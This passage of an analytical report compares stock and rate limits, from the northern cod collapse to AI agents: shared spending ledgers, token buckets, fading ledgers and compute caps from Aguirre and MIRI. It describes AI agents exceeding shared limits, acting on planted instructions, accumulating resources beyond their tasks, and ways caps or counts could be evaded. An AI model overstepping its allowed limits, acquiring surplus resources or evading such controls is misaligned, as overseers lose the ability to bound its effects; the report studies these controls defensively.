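Yet the scientists found the error three years before the fishery closed. Their revised assessment in early 1989 implied that the target rate would allow a catch of 125,000 tonnes that year, less than half of the previous quota. The government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, which the scientists expected to keep the stock about level. A rule that set the quota automatically from the estimate would have required the full cut to 125,000 tonnes.

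Researchers disagree about how much the commercial data contributed to the collapse. In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) re-estimated the stock from research surveys alone. He agreed that the commercial data had inflated the estimates in some years, but found no evidence that the relationship scientists had assumed between catch rates and the number of fish was a significant factor in the collapse.

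The cod also began to die in far greater numbers from other causes. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), natural mortality among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. These are continuous rates, so 0.4 means that about a third of the fish die within a year, and 2.5 means that 92% do. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991.

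Even so, Schijns, Froese and colleagues conclude from a logistic model in *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (2021) that the fishery could have continued with lower catches if Canada had stabilised fishing in time. Most plausibly, the overestimates kept quotas too high for years, the government then cut them too little, and natural deaths jumped when the stock was already too depleted to withstand the loss. Canada closed the fishery in 1992 and expected the closure to last two years. It lasted 32, although limited inshore fishing continued in most of them.

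### The fishery today

Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024. It raised the quota from 18,000 to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 (Government of Canada, *Northern cod commercial fishery*, 2025) and to 59,000 in June 2026. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes (range 423,000 to 696,000), which is 2.3 times the limit. There is a 70% chance that the stock is in the "healthy zone".

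The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) gives a total harvest rate of 12%. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts the total catch, including recreational and foreign fishing on top of the quota, at more than 65,000 tonnes. That is 12% of the spawning stock, which matches the government's figure. The department has projected the effects of catches near that level by 2029.

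| Yearly catch (tonnes) | Chance that the stock shrinks | Chance that it falls below the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21% | 1% |
| 42,867 | 36% | 3% |
| 64,301 | 44% | 5% |
| 85,734 | 53% | 8% |

Oceana Canada, a conservation group, objects to the word "healthy". In the group's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026), its fishery scientist Rebecca Schijns says that the same amount of fish counted as critically depleted a few years ago. The group attributes the new status largely to changes in the reference points, the stock levels that separate the zones. The department acknowledges that it lowered the reference points and that the stock's apparent status has improved more than the amount of fish alone would justify. But Oceana goes too far in denying any meaningful increase, since the department's estimate of the spawning stock rose from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to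 542,000 in 2026.

The estimates are still unstable, this time in the other direction. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) reports that the model had been underestimating the spawning stock. The 2026 assessment solved the problem by leaving out tagging data since 2020, but nobody yet knows why fishers return so few tags. The 2025 survey was also incomplete.

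Canada has set a limit and an upper level for the northern cod stock, but it has no agreed formula for setting the catch when the stock is between or above them. The quota has more than tripled in two years, while the estimated spawning stock grew by 60%. The catch is still far below that of the 1980s, and a gradual rule can also raise catches faster than the stock grows. But without a formula, nobody can check whether the increase follows from the assessment, or predict how much the quota would be cut after a bad assessment.

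An agreed formula would not guarantee recovery. Cod in the neighbouring area, 3Ps, have been in the "critical zone" since 2000, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada. The department has adopted a procedure for setting the quota there as part of a rebuilding plan. Yet Fagan (2026) reports in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* that the stock is now at its lowest recorded level.

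### Conditions for copying the rule

A gradual rule can also limit a harmful stock if the permitted rate falls as the stock rises, though applying this to AI is an inference from the fisheries rules. Suppose people can tolerate 100 units of some side effect. An operator may add 10 units a month while the stock is below 60, and from there the allowance falls in a straight line to zero at 100. If the persistence β is 0.95, the stock settles at about 83, with additions of about 4 a month. If β is 0.99, it settles at about 96, and if the effect is permanent, it approaches 100 without passing it. A fixed limit of 5 a month would keep the stock to 100 if β were 0.95, but would let it reach 500 if β were 0.99. The gradual rule doesn't need an estimate of β because the allowance depends on the stock itself.

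Adjusting the permitted rate to the stock depends on frequent measurement. At 10 units a month, a permanent stock goes from a trigger of 60 to a limit of 100 in four months. If the operator measured it only once a year, it could reach 180 before the permitted rate changed. The interval between measurements has to be much shorter than the shortest time in which the stock could go from the trigger to the limit.

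The measurements must also be free of large bias. Random errors partly cancel over time, but a bias in one direction makes the allowance consistently too high or too low. The dangerous error is to overestimate a fish stock but to underestimate the stock of a harmful side effect. If the operator detects only 60% of a permanent effect, the allowance doesn't reach zero until the true stock is 167. Catch rates misled the cod scientists because better boats caught more cod without there being more cod. Complaint counts could mislead an operator in a similar way, since they can fall because people have stopped complaining rather than because the side effect has shrunk. An independent survey of the people affected is a useful check, provided that nobody dismisses it when it disagrees with the operator's estimate.

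For a valued stock that regrows, the permitted rate also has to fall faster than the stock. A fixed fraction falls only in proportion to the stock, which is enough in the logistic model but not if a small stock loses some of its ability to regrow. Schijns and colleagues allow for this loss by multiplying growth by 4x/K when the stock is below a quarter of carrying capacity. In the example with r = 0.4 and K = 1,000, this reduces growth at a stock of 100 tonnes from 36 tonnes to about 14, while a 20% catch removes 20. Below about 146 tonnes, the stock declines towards zero under the 20% rule even though the catch shrinks every year. At about 146 tonnes, the catch under the 40-10 rule is only 12 tonnes while the stock grows by 29, so the stock recovers.

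## Making a limit hold across many instances and periods

Canada's cod quota covers the whole fishery, so the permitted catch stays the same however many boats take part. Operators of AI systems often limit each instance instead, so the permitted total grows with the number of instances. A limit also has to hold over time. Most rate limits renew, and each renewal permits further additions.

### Why a limit per instance fails

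If each of N instances may add c units a day, together they can add N × c units a day without any of them breaking its limit. An operator can start a thousand more instances in minutes, whereas building more fishing boats takes years.

Having each instance check a shared budget before acting doesn't help much. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of 10. Both check and correctly find that neither has spent anything, then each spends 6, for a total of 12.

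Microsoft found a related bug while testing TokenOps, its system for controlling what agents spend on calls to language models. Two agents shared a task with a $2 cap, but each kept its own count of spending, so together they could spend $4. The system had passed every test. The developers fixed the bug by replacing the separate counts with one ledger that both agents use. In trials, 26 of 27 runs finished within their cap, compared with 18 of 27 without spending controls.

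Showing agents the running total does not reliably keep them within a limit either. Heng gave teams of three agents a shared limit of 20 commands. The teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four out of five when they could see the running total. They stayed within it in every run only when the software around them kept the count and refused the twenty-first command. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the last result was not due to chance, because the agents could not run a command that the software refused.

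The operator can also divide the budget into fixed shares, one for each agent. The agents then don't need a shared ledger, but an agent can't use what another leaves over, and the shares shrink as the number of agents grows.

### A simulation of purchasing agents

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler) simulates 50 AI agents that buy supplies for one company. Each agent handles one product line, may spend up to $50,000 per order, and has its own rate limit. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure per trading day, where exposure is the money it could not get back. An order that is 75% recoverable therefore counts for a quarter of its price.

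The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. In a normal step, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase. For 50 steps, a warning of rising prices raises that chance to 5%. On average, the agents make about 24 proposals in the normal steps and 125 during the warning. The median order is about $15,000, and the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average. If the mean order is about $16,000, the 149 orders leave roughly $600,000 unrecovered.

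The results agree with this estimate. With only individual limits, exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerance and exceeded it in all 300 runs. With a shared ledger, exposure averaged about 0.48 times the tolerance and never exceeded it.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then changed the number of agents while keeping the tolerance at $250,000. Under individual limits, ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but exposure rose to 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. Exposure grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of agents, with each agent adding about 4.8% of the tolerance, so individual limits stop keeping the total within the tolerance at around 21 agents. The shared ledger kept exposure near 0.48 times the tolerance for every number of agents tested.

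Before each purchase, the ledger software checks whether the charge would take the total above $250,000. If not, it reserves the amount in the same step, so two agents cannot both claim the last of the budget. It confirms the charge if the purchase goes through and cancels the reservation otherwise. Reserving and confirming took 2.6 millionths of a second on a single computer, though a ledger that has to survive crashes or serve several computers would be slower.

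Fixed shares would work badly here. Fifty equal shares would be $5,000 each, but the ledger charges $7,800 for a median order, so most agents could not place even one. With 1,000 agents, each share would be $250.

### Charging for the loss that remains

The charge depends on how much the company would lose after trying to recover its money. A cancelled draft order leaves almost no loss, whereas a signed long-term contract can leave a large one. Nobody knows the loss in advance, so the ledger charges an amount that exceeds the actual loss in 95% of cases. In the simulation, this amount is 52% of the price. The average loss is 25% of the price, so a full ledger corresponds to an average loss of 0.25/0.52, or 0.48, of the tolerance.

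Counting actions against the limit according to their type also lets agents do more. In a test that mixed refundable and final purchases, agents could make purchases worth 1.8 times as much in total as under a cap that counted every purchase at full price. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the types were more alike.

However, the ledger caps total charges, so it limits losses only if the charges are right. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. At half the correct charge, a full ledger corresponds to an average loss of 96% of the tolerance, which leaves little room for above-average losses. When they made the charges four times too high, agents could carry out only 5% of the proposed purchases by value. An operator soon notices charges that are too high because agents stop working, but charges that are too low are harder to spot because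 the ledger looks fine.

Correlated losses cause a similar failure. A charge of 52% is cautious as long as good recoveries on some orders offset poor recoveries on others, but they can't if the price warning makes recovery harder for every order at once. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated this by lowering the average recovery during the burst from 75% to 25%. The average loss on those orders rose to 75% of the price while the ledger still charged 52%, and exposure exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs.

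Raising the charges during the burst helped only if it happened almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, exposure still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than leaving the charges unchanged. This is probably because the ledger fills so quickly. The burst brings about 2.5 orders per step at a charge of roughly $8,000 each, which would fill an empty ledger in 12 steps, and routine orders have already filled part of it.

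Instances of an AI system are likely to act together because they often receive the same information. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, the task largely determined which external action an agent took, such as a payment or a deletion. In the other, on average, 84% of the runs that encountered the same planted instruction took the same external action. These records support the simulated burst of purchases, but they contain no losses, so they can't be used to estimate how often recovery worsens for everyone at once.

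An operator who cannot rule that out can charge each order at its full price. The tolerance then holds however much is recovered, provided an order can't lose more than it cost, but the agents can buy only about half as much as they could at a charge of 52%. Deliberate evasion can also break the guarantee, so the operator has to set the charges outside the agents' control.

### What the ledger cost in refused work

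With a budget equal to the tolerance, the ledger let through all routine purchases before the burst and 14% of those during it. The budget covered only about 30 average orders, so it ran out early in the burst. Routine purchases then had to wait for the next window, even if they were unrelated to the price warning.

A larger budget reduces these refusals but weakens the protection. At twice the tolerance, exposure exceeded the limit in up to 33% of runs. Halving the budget still allowed 93% of routine purchases.

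Separate budgets for groups of agents help when one group would otherwise use up the shared budget. In one test, a single workflow used so much of the shared budget that another could complete only 48% of its work. Capping each workflow at 60% of the budget raised the second workflow's completion rate to 89%, and total use still stayed within the overall limit.

The operator can also let people approve a limited number of extra purchases. This restored 93% of the work after the burst and added $75,000 of exposure, which the software recorded separately. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler do not count approved exposure as exceeding the tolerance. That is reasonable when a company risks its own money. But when a side effect harms other people, the operator's approval doesn't reduce the harm, so approved additions should count against the limit too.

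The simulation leaves out refunds, which would free up room in the ledger, so it probably overstates how much work would be refused. It probably also overstates safety, because the researchers calculated the charges from the recovery rates they had built into the simulation, and a real operator would have to estimate those rates.

### When the allowance renews

If a shared limit of 100 units a day renews at midnight, the instances can add 100 units just before midnight and another 100 just after. Turner's epoch budget has the same gap. A sliding window closes it by applying the limit to the total added in the last 24 hours, at every moment. *Re-DPoctor* (2017), a system for releasing health data, uses a rule of this kind over several days. Each day, it can use what remains of the cap after subtracting its use on the previous days in the window.

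Computer networks often limit traffic with a token bucket, an imaginary bucket that gains allowances at a steady rate r and holds at most b. Each action uses up allowances, and an action that needs more than the bucket holds waits or fails. The allowances used over any period of length T total at most b + rT, because the bucket starts with at most b and gains at most rT. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives the example of a bucket that holds allowances for four packets of data and gains one every 3 milliseconds. When the bucket is full, a sender can send four packets at once, and the bucket then takes 12 milliseconds to refill.

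A bucket that holds 100 units and gains 100 a day allows 200 in the first 24 hours. To keep every 24-hour period within 100, the capacity plus one day's inflow must not exceed 100, for example a capacity of 20 and an inflow of 80.

If each of N instances has its own bucket, the total can reach N(b + rT), so the instances have to share one bucket to keep the total within b + rT. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose a shared bucket for AI agents' permissions in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. An agent uses units for each minute it holds extra access to files or tools, and any agents it starts draw on the same bucket. In their worked example, the bucket holds 600 units and gains 5 a minute, so the agents can use at most 900 units in an hour. Each minute of read access uses at least one unit. Parkinson and colleagues point out that this limits access but not harm,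 because an agent can leak a secret in seconds. They recommend separate approval for access if its misuse would be irreversible.

None of these rules limits the lifetime total. Apple's system for collecting data about emojis, new words and searches had the same gap. It added random noise to each item so that the item revealed little about the user. Researchers measure what an item can still reveal as a "privacy loss", and the losses from separate items add up. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) found that Apple's software allowed a combined loss of up to 16 a day for four kinds of data and renewed the allowance every day, so the permitted total after a year was 5,840. Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration*, warn that renewing such an allowance multiplies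 the worst-case loss by the number of renewals.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested renewal with a campaign of purchases spread over three windows. Because the full budget was restored in each window, 72% of the campaign got through. They also tried a single ledger for the whole period, with a budget of 1.5 times the tolerance, but it either caused an outage or made no difference. The outage occurred because routine purchases typically use about 85% of one window's budget, or 2.55 times the tolerance over three windows, so they would exhaust the long-term ledger before the end of the second window. A budget large enough for routine purchases would leave a lot of room for a campaign that started early.

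Any finite lifetime budget has this drawback if the activity never ends. *Cohere* (2023), a system for managing privacy budgets, avoids it by dividing users into groups and regularly replacing the group whose data it has used longest with a new one. The system can then keep running while each user's total stays finite. This resembles moving to a new field when the old one has reached its cumulative limit for lead. This kind of rotation doesn't work when there is only one of the thing at risk, such as a country's labour market.

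Two token buckets can control bursts and the longer-term average. In one example from *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, the first bucket allows about one packet per millisecond, and the second allows one every 5 milliseconds with bursts of up to six. A sender with many packets waiting can send seven in the first 5.5 milliseconds. The next goes out at 10 milliseconds, followed by one every 5 milliseconds, so the lifetime total still grows without limit, but more slowly.

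### A ledger that fades with the effect

For an effect that fades, the ledger's entries can fade at the same rate. Let L(t) be the ledger's total in period t and K the limit:

L(t) = βL(t−1) + e(t), and the software refuses any addition that would take L(t) above K

The ledger's total follows the same balance equation as the stock, so the two are equal and the rule is a stock limit. It allows at most K in the first period and, once the ledger is full, at most (1−β)K in each later period.

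The table compares the rules for an effect with a β of 0.9 per day, starting from zero.

| Rule | Most in any 24 hours | Most in the first 365 days | Highest stock | Caps the lifetime total? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 per calendar day | 200 | 36,500 | about 1,000 | no |
| 100 in any 24 hours | 100 | 36,500 | about 1,000 | no |
| Token bucket: capacity 20, inflow 80 a day | 100 | 29,220 | about 800 | no |
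| Ledger of 100, entries fade by 10% a day | 110 | 3,740 | 100 | only if β is 1 |
| Ledger of 100, entries never fade | 100 | 100 | 100 | yes |

The fading ledger permits far more activity over the year than the permanent one and has the same highest stock.

The ledger protects people only if its entries fade no faster than the effect. With a limit of 100 units, if the entries fade by 10% a day but the effect fades by only 2%, the ledger allows 10 new units a day and the actual stock rises toward 500 units, five times the limit.

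Privacy researchers have proposed similar rules. *Temporally Discounted Differential Privacy for Evolving Datasets on an Infinite Horizon* (2019) gives past privacy losses less weight because an old leak may no longer be relevant. Andersson and colleagues let the permitted loss for each item grow as the item ages, because a visit to a website a week ago may be less sensitive than one a minute ago. Both approaches make sense only for information that becomes less sensitive over time. Someone's location last week may not matter much today, but a genetic test result stays true for life.

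Parkinson and colleagues include in their proposal a surcharge on access for agents that have made other requests recently. In their example, each request's contribution to the surcharge halves every 30 minutes. A burst of requests therefore quickly becomes expensive, while an agent that asks only occasionally pays little extra.

### Carrying unused allowances forward

In emissions trading, the regulator issues allowances each year, and companies can often save unused ones for later. Suppose the regulator issues 100 allowances a year for ten years. Without saving, emissions can't exceed 100 in any year. With saving, only the running total matters, so emissions can reach 300 in the third year if there were none in the first two. If companies can also borrow from later years, the only remaining limit is 1,000 over the decade. Gerlagh and Heijmans (2018), in *Regulating Stock Externalities*,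 express this for two periods as q₁ + q₂ = Q, where q₁ and q₂ are emissions in each period and Q is the fixed total.

Annual caps thus become a cumulative cap. This suits a permanent effect, since the final stock is the same whichever year the additions are made. The cumulative cap is a lifetime cap only if the total number of allowances is finite.

Letting operators save unused allowances one-to-one for later years is unsafe when the effect fades. If β is 0.5 per year, additions of 100 a year keep the stock below 200. But if operators saved their allowances for nine years and used all 1,000 in the tenth, the stock would jump to 1,000. Gerlagh and Heijmans likewise consider one-to-one exchange between years correct for a pure stock pollutant but not for a flow pollutant.

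Under a limit on the stock, the balance equation implies that a saved allowance should keep only a fraction β of its value each year. Adding one unit less this year lowers next year's stock by β, which makes room for β more units then. In the example, the savings from nine years would shrink to about 100 allowances. Using them along with the 100 new ones would bring the stock to 200, the level that steady additions approach. A fading ledger makes this adjustment automatically. A token bucket limits saving more crudely, by discarding any allowances above its capacity.

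Gerlagh and Heijmans also argue that even for a permanent pollutant, the total emissions allowed should sometimes change. If companies use more allowances than expected this year, the regulator learns that cutting emissions costs more than it thought. Under ordinary saving and borrowing, each extra unit used now means one less later. In their two-period model, with cost surprises that do not carry over, the regulator should reduce the later allocation by only D/(C+D) of a unit for each extra unit used now. As in the comparison of taxes and caps, C is how steeply the cost of further cuts rises and D is how steeply the damage rises. If C and D are equal, the reduction is half a unit. If the damage rises very steeply, as it does near a dangerous threshold, the reduction approaches a full unit and the total should stay nearly fixed.

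### Late reports

Some operators monitor the total and stop the system when the reported total reaches the cap, rather than checking actions against a ledger in advance. Because the instances keep adding to the total before each report arrives, the total exceeds the cap by roughly the rate of additions multiplied by the reporting delay.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this with a circuit breaker, a switch that halts all agents once the observed loss reaches the tolerance. With instant reports, exposure ended slightly above the tolerance, at 1.03 times, because the breaker reacts only after a purchase has gone through. When reports were delayed by 50 steps, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as much as the 2.4 times under individual limits alone, because most of the 50-step burst was over before the breaker reacted.

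Microsoft explains that monthly spending caps have the same weakness, because the total becomes known only after the run that overspent has finished. TokenOps instead compares spending with the cap before each call. A strict check reads the shared ledger every time, which adds a short network delay when the agents run in separate processes. The default check reads a local copy and updates the ledger just after the call, which is faster, but several agents can then act on the same outdated total.

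This matters more when each action is large. If a thousand instances each start a 5-cent call based on the same outdated total, they can exceed the cap by $50, but if each places a $50,000 order, the excess can be $50 million. The strict check is therefore worth the delay for large actions that are hard to undo.

Stopping an agent can also take time. Parkinson and colleagues note that when an operator withdraws a permission, other computers may still hold a copy of it, and requests already under way will finish. They would add the access agents can use during this delay to the bound b + rT.

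If some delay is unavoidable, the operator has to stop the instances before the reported total reaches the cap. Suppose 1,000 instances each add 0.01 units a minute and reports arrive an hour late. The instances add 600 units in that hour, so the operator has to stop them when the report shows 400 to stay within a cap of 1,000. Running 2,000 instances would add 1,200 units in that hour, so no stopping point would be early enough. The operator would then have to shorten the delay, run fewer instances, or reserve each addition in a shared ledger before it happens.

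## Limits on the resources AI systems acquire and use

An AI agent that runs an online shop needs money, computing power, accounts with suppliers and access to a customer database. It may acquire more of these than its task requires, because spare resources help with almost any later task. This surplus is a side effect that builds up if nobody takes it back when the task ends.

### What a system holds, acquires and uses up

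A system's holdings are a stock, while what it acquires and what it uses up are flows. Suppose an AI agent running a shop starts with $10,000, takes in $6,000 a month and spends $4,000. A $5,000 monthly spending cap would never restrict its spending, yet after ten years the agent would hold $250,000.

Engineers measure the work a computer has done in operations, and the speed of its chips in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. A system can't save a chip's idle hours for later, so a cap on the number of chips it holds also caps the operations it can perform in a day. But a monthly cap on operations doesn't limit how many chips the system holds.

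Access rights last until somebody revokes them, so their persistence β is 1. An agent that gains one permission a day and gives none back holds 365 after a year, and anyone who takes over the agent can use them all. Unspent money also persists, but the agent can return it, and the bank balance shows the return.

For chips, β depends on the unit. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of an online essay by Anthony Aguirre, cites a study in which the cost of a given level of computing performance fell by about 30% a year. A ledger in dollars would therefore have an annual β of about 0.7. In operations per second, β is close to 1 until the chip breaks, because a year-old chip still runs as fast as it did when new. If a rule caps the market value of an operator's chips at $100 million, the operator can buy more as the old ones lose value, and after five years the chips could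 perform almost six times as many operations per second as at the start.

### When holdings earn more holdings

Some resources grow without any purchase. Money earns interest or trading profits, an owner can rent out idle chips, and an account with administrator rights can create further accounts. If g is the return per period and e(t) is what the system buys, its holdings H follow a version of the balance equation in which β is greater than 1:

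H(t) = (1+g)H(t−1) + e(t)

The table starts from 100 units and compares purchases of 2 units a month with a return of 5% a month.

| Months | Purchases only | Return only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 124 | 180 | 211 |
| 24 | 148 | 323 | 412 |
| 60 | 220 | 1,868 | 2,575 |

At a return of 5% a month, holdings grow by 80% in a year even under a complete ban on purchases. They double about every 14 months and never level off.

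A cap on purchases limits some of the growth in an agent's resources. If the agent rents out chips and spends the income on more chips, the new chips count as purchases. But once the agent reaches the cap, the income accumulates as cash, which it can spend when the rule changes or on something the rule doesn't cover. A limit on holdings should therefore include every resource that the agent can readily exchange for another.

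Depreciation offsets some of the growth. Chips that lose 30% of their value in a year lose about 2.9% a month, so a return of 5% a month leaves net growth of 1.9% a month, or 26% a year. The holdings would shrink in value on their own only if the return were below about 3% a month.

### A cap or an expiry date

Holdings that grow by themselves or never expire need a cap on the total. A cap is also right when merely having the resource is dangerous, as with an unused password to a payment system.

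For some resources, a rate limit combined with expiry dates can replace a stock limit. If a system can acquire at most R units per period and each lasts n periods, it never holds more than n × R. An agent that may obtain ten permissions a day, each valid for a week, holds at most 70. If each were valid for a year, it could hold 3,650. This works only if a renewal counts as a new acquisition and the agent cannot approve its own renewals. It doesn't work for resources the agent can copy or convert. For example, when a password expires, the agent still has the files it used the password to download.

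Aguirre describes how permission to use computing power could expire. Chips would carry out only a licensed amount of training or running, after which the user would need new permission from a "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. If each licence covered a small amount, the governor could switch a model off by not renewing the licence. A cap on holdings requires somebody to notice an excess and take resources away from a system that is using them, whereas a licence runs out without anyone having to act. However, a late renewal would also stop legitimate work.

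A cap on holdings disrupts work most when demand is uneven. Suppose an operator needs 40 chips on 27 days of the month and 100 chips on the last three, but a rule caps its holdings at 60. The cap leaves 120 of the month's 1,380 chip-days of work undone, or 9%. If the work can wait, the operator can finish it in the first six days of the next month, when it needs only 40 of its 60 chips for other work. If the work is urgent, such as processing a payroll, the operator has to leave it undone or pay someone else to do it.

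When holdings earn a return, a cap makes the system give up growth. In the 5% example, a cap of 100 makes the system hand over 5 units each month, so the owner receives 60 units in the first year. Without the cap, the holdings would have grown by 80 units, with the additional 20 coming from reinvested returns.

Developers also write rules for models about acquiring resources. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, listed accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources among the goals that a model must not adopt for itself. The rule restricts a model's motives but sets no numerical limit. A thousand instances whose tasks each need 50 accounts can obtain 50,000 accounts without breaking this rule, so limiting the total still requires a shared ledger.

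### Aguirre's two caps on computing power

The clearest proposal to pair a stock limit with a rate limit for AI comes from Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that governments should prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, because nobody could control it. He would impose two hard caps on computation:

- At most 10²⁷ operations in total may go into any output of an AI model.
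- A running AI system may perform at most 10²⁰ operations per second.

The cap on total computation is meant to keep AI from becoming too powerful, since models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. The cap on speed is meant to keep AI from operating too quickly for people to follow. Aguirre warns that superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than humans.

A system running at the maximum speed would reach the maximum total in 10²⁷/10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Without the cap on speed, a large enough cluster of chips could perform all 10²⁷ operations in one day, at 116 times the maximum speed. The cap on the total is also necessary, because a system running at the maximum speed for a year would perform 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations, more than three times the maximum total.

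The figure of 116 days is right only if the count starts from zero, but a model has already used computation in training. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the total for an output as every computation that could have changed it, including training the model, preparing its data and running any other models that contributed. If training took 10²⁶ operations, the model would have 9 × 10²⁶ left, enough for 104 days at full speed, and if training took the whole 10²⁷, it could not lawfully produce any output.

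The total uses what this report calls gross counting, because no computation ever drops out with age. But the count can restart. When a model's output becomes the input for another computation, the earlier operations count only back to the point where a human made "a significant change to the input". An agent that works alone for months therefore uses up its allowance, while one that receives substantial new direction from people can keep running. This fits Aguirre's purpose fairly well, but someone would have to define a significant change, or a company could have employees make small edits to reset the count.

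The definitions also don't limit the number of systems. A thousand separate systems could each run at 10²⁰ operations per second. If they exchanged results, each system's computation would count toward the others' totals, so the caps restrict large teams of cooperating instances better than large numbers of independent ones. A side effect that grows with total activity, such as higher electricity prices, would need its own limit.

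At first, the limit would affect only large operators. By Aguirre's rough conversion, 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 10,000 of its newer B200s, which would cost about $500 million. Operators would have to report at lower thresholds, 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ per second. A cluster faster than 10¹⁸ operations per second would also need regular permission from the governor.

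### What could make the caps fail

Better algorithms are the most serious problem for a limit on computation. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. He concedes that if the most capable AI systems improve at that pace, such a limit "would not be a useful one for very long". But he argues that an international agency could lower the cap as algorithms improve, and that even a temporary limit would gain time to develop something better.

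The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses a factor of about 3 a year for AI in general and says that recent data suggest a faster trend. At a rate between 2.5 and 3, a cap would have to fall to between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations by December 2026, and to between 4 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ by March 2028, to stay as strict as 10²⁷ was when Aguirre published his essay in March 2025. The cap on speed also becomes less strict wherever better algorithms let a model do the same work with fewer operations.

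MIRI's own proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's total, and have inspectors monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To keep better algorithms from eroding these limits, it would also restrict research into them, and inspectors would check that monitored runs used only algorithms from before the agreement. MIRI says nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI would need, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff.

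A lower cap is harder to enforce. A training run of 10²⁴ operations costs about a million dollars, which many organisations can afford, and a small cluster is easier to hide than one of 100,000 chips. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the smallest cluster its agreement would monitor, would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. MIRI hopes somebody would notice a run that long, but admits that monitoring clusters that small probably wouldn't be reliable.

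Computation is also a weak proxy for risk. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and says that a cap probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless it is quite low. He defends the cap because regulators can measure and verify computation, and he treats it as a backstop to strict liability and safety licensing. MIRI also argues for limiting computation rather than capability, because nobody knows what a model can do until after it is trained, and by then it may be too late to contain it.

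Recent figures show that training computation has become a poor measure of capability. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic's leading models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including the later stages of training, and in many cases considerably less. A reply notes that this covers most of the Claude models released this year, so the largest may have used more. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's figure is better evidence about its own models than Sacks's round number. If it is right, a developer could train a model with ten times the computation of a typical new Claude and still barely reach Aguirre's cap, so the cap would have to start much lower to prevent much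 training.

Some developers are considering a different measure, pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. A better algorithm lowers the loss even if the computation stays the same, so a limit on loss would account for much of the progress that a cap on operations misses. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

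Aguirre accepts that the caps will also become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper. As chips improve, a cap on speed applies to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to a single processor. If costs keep falling by 30% a year, the $500 million cluster would cost about $14 million in ten years.

Aguirre is more confident in his answer to the objection that enforcement would require intrusive surveillance. Only a handful of companies design and make the chips, and one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them. The chips could report how much computation they perform without revealing the data or the model. This addresses the worry about ordinary users' privacy better than the worry about abuse of power, because whoever grants the licences could still shut down a competitor or a critic. Aguirre suggests that several governors could share control, with each licence requiring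 signatures from a minimum number of them.

### Legal thresholds trigger duties

Existing laws also set thresholds for total computation, but a company that crosses one only takes on extra duties, whereas exceeding Aguirre's or MIRI's limit would break the rules.

| Rule | What it counts | Line, in operations | Above the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aguirre's total cap | training and running behind one output | 10²⁷ | prohibited |
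| Aguirre's speed cap | speed of a running system | 10²⁰ per second | prohibited |
| MIRI's proposal | a training run | 10²⁴ | prohibited |
| EU AI Act | cumulative training | 10²⁵ | extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | cumulative training | 10²⁶ | publication and reporting |
| New York's RAISE Act | training | 10²⁶ | registration and reporting |

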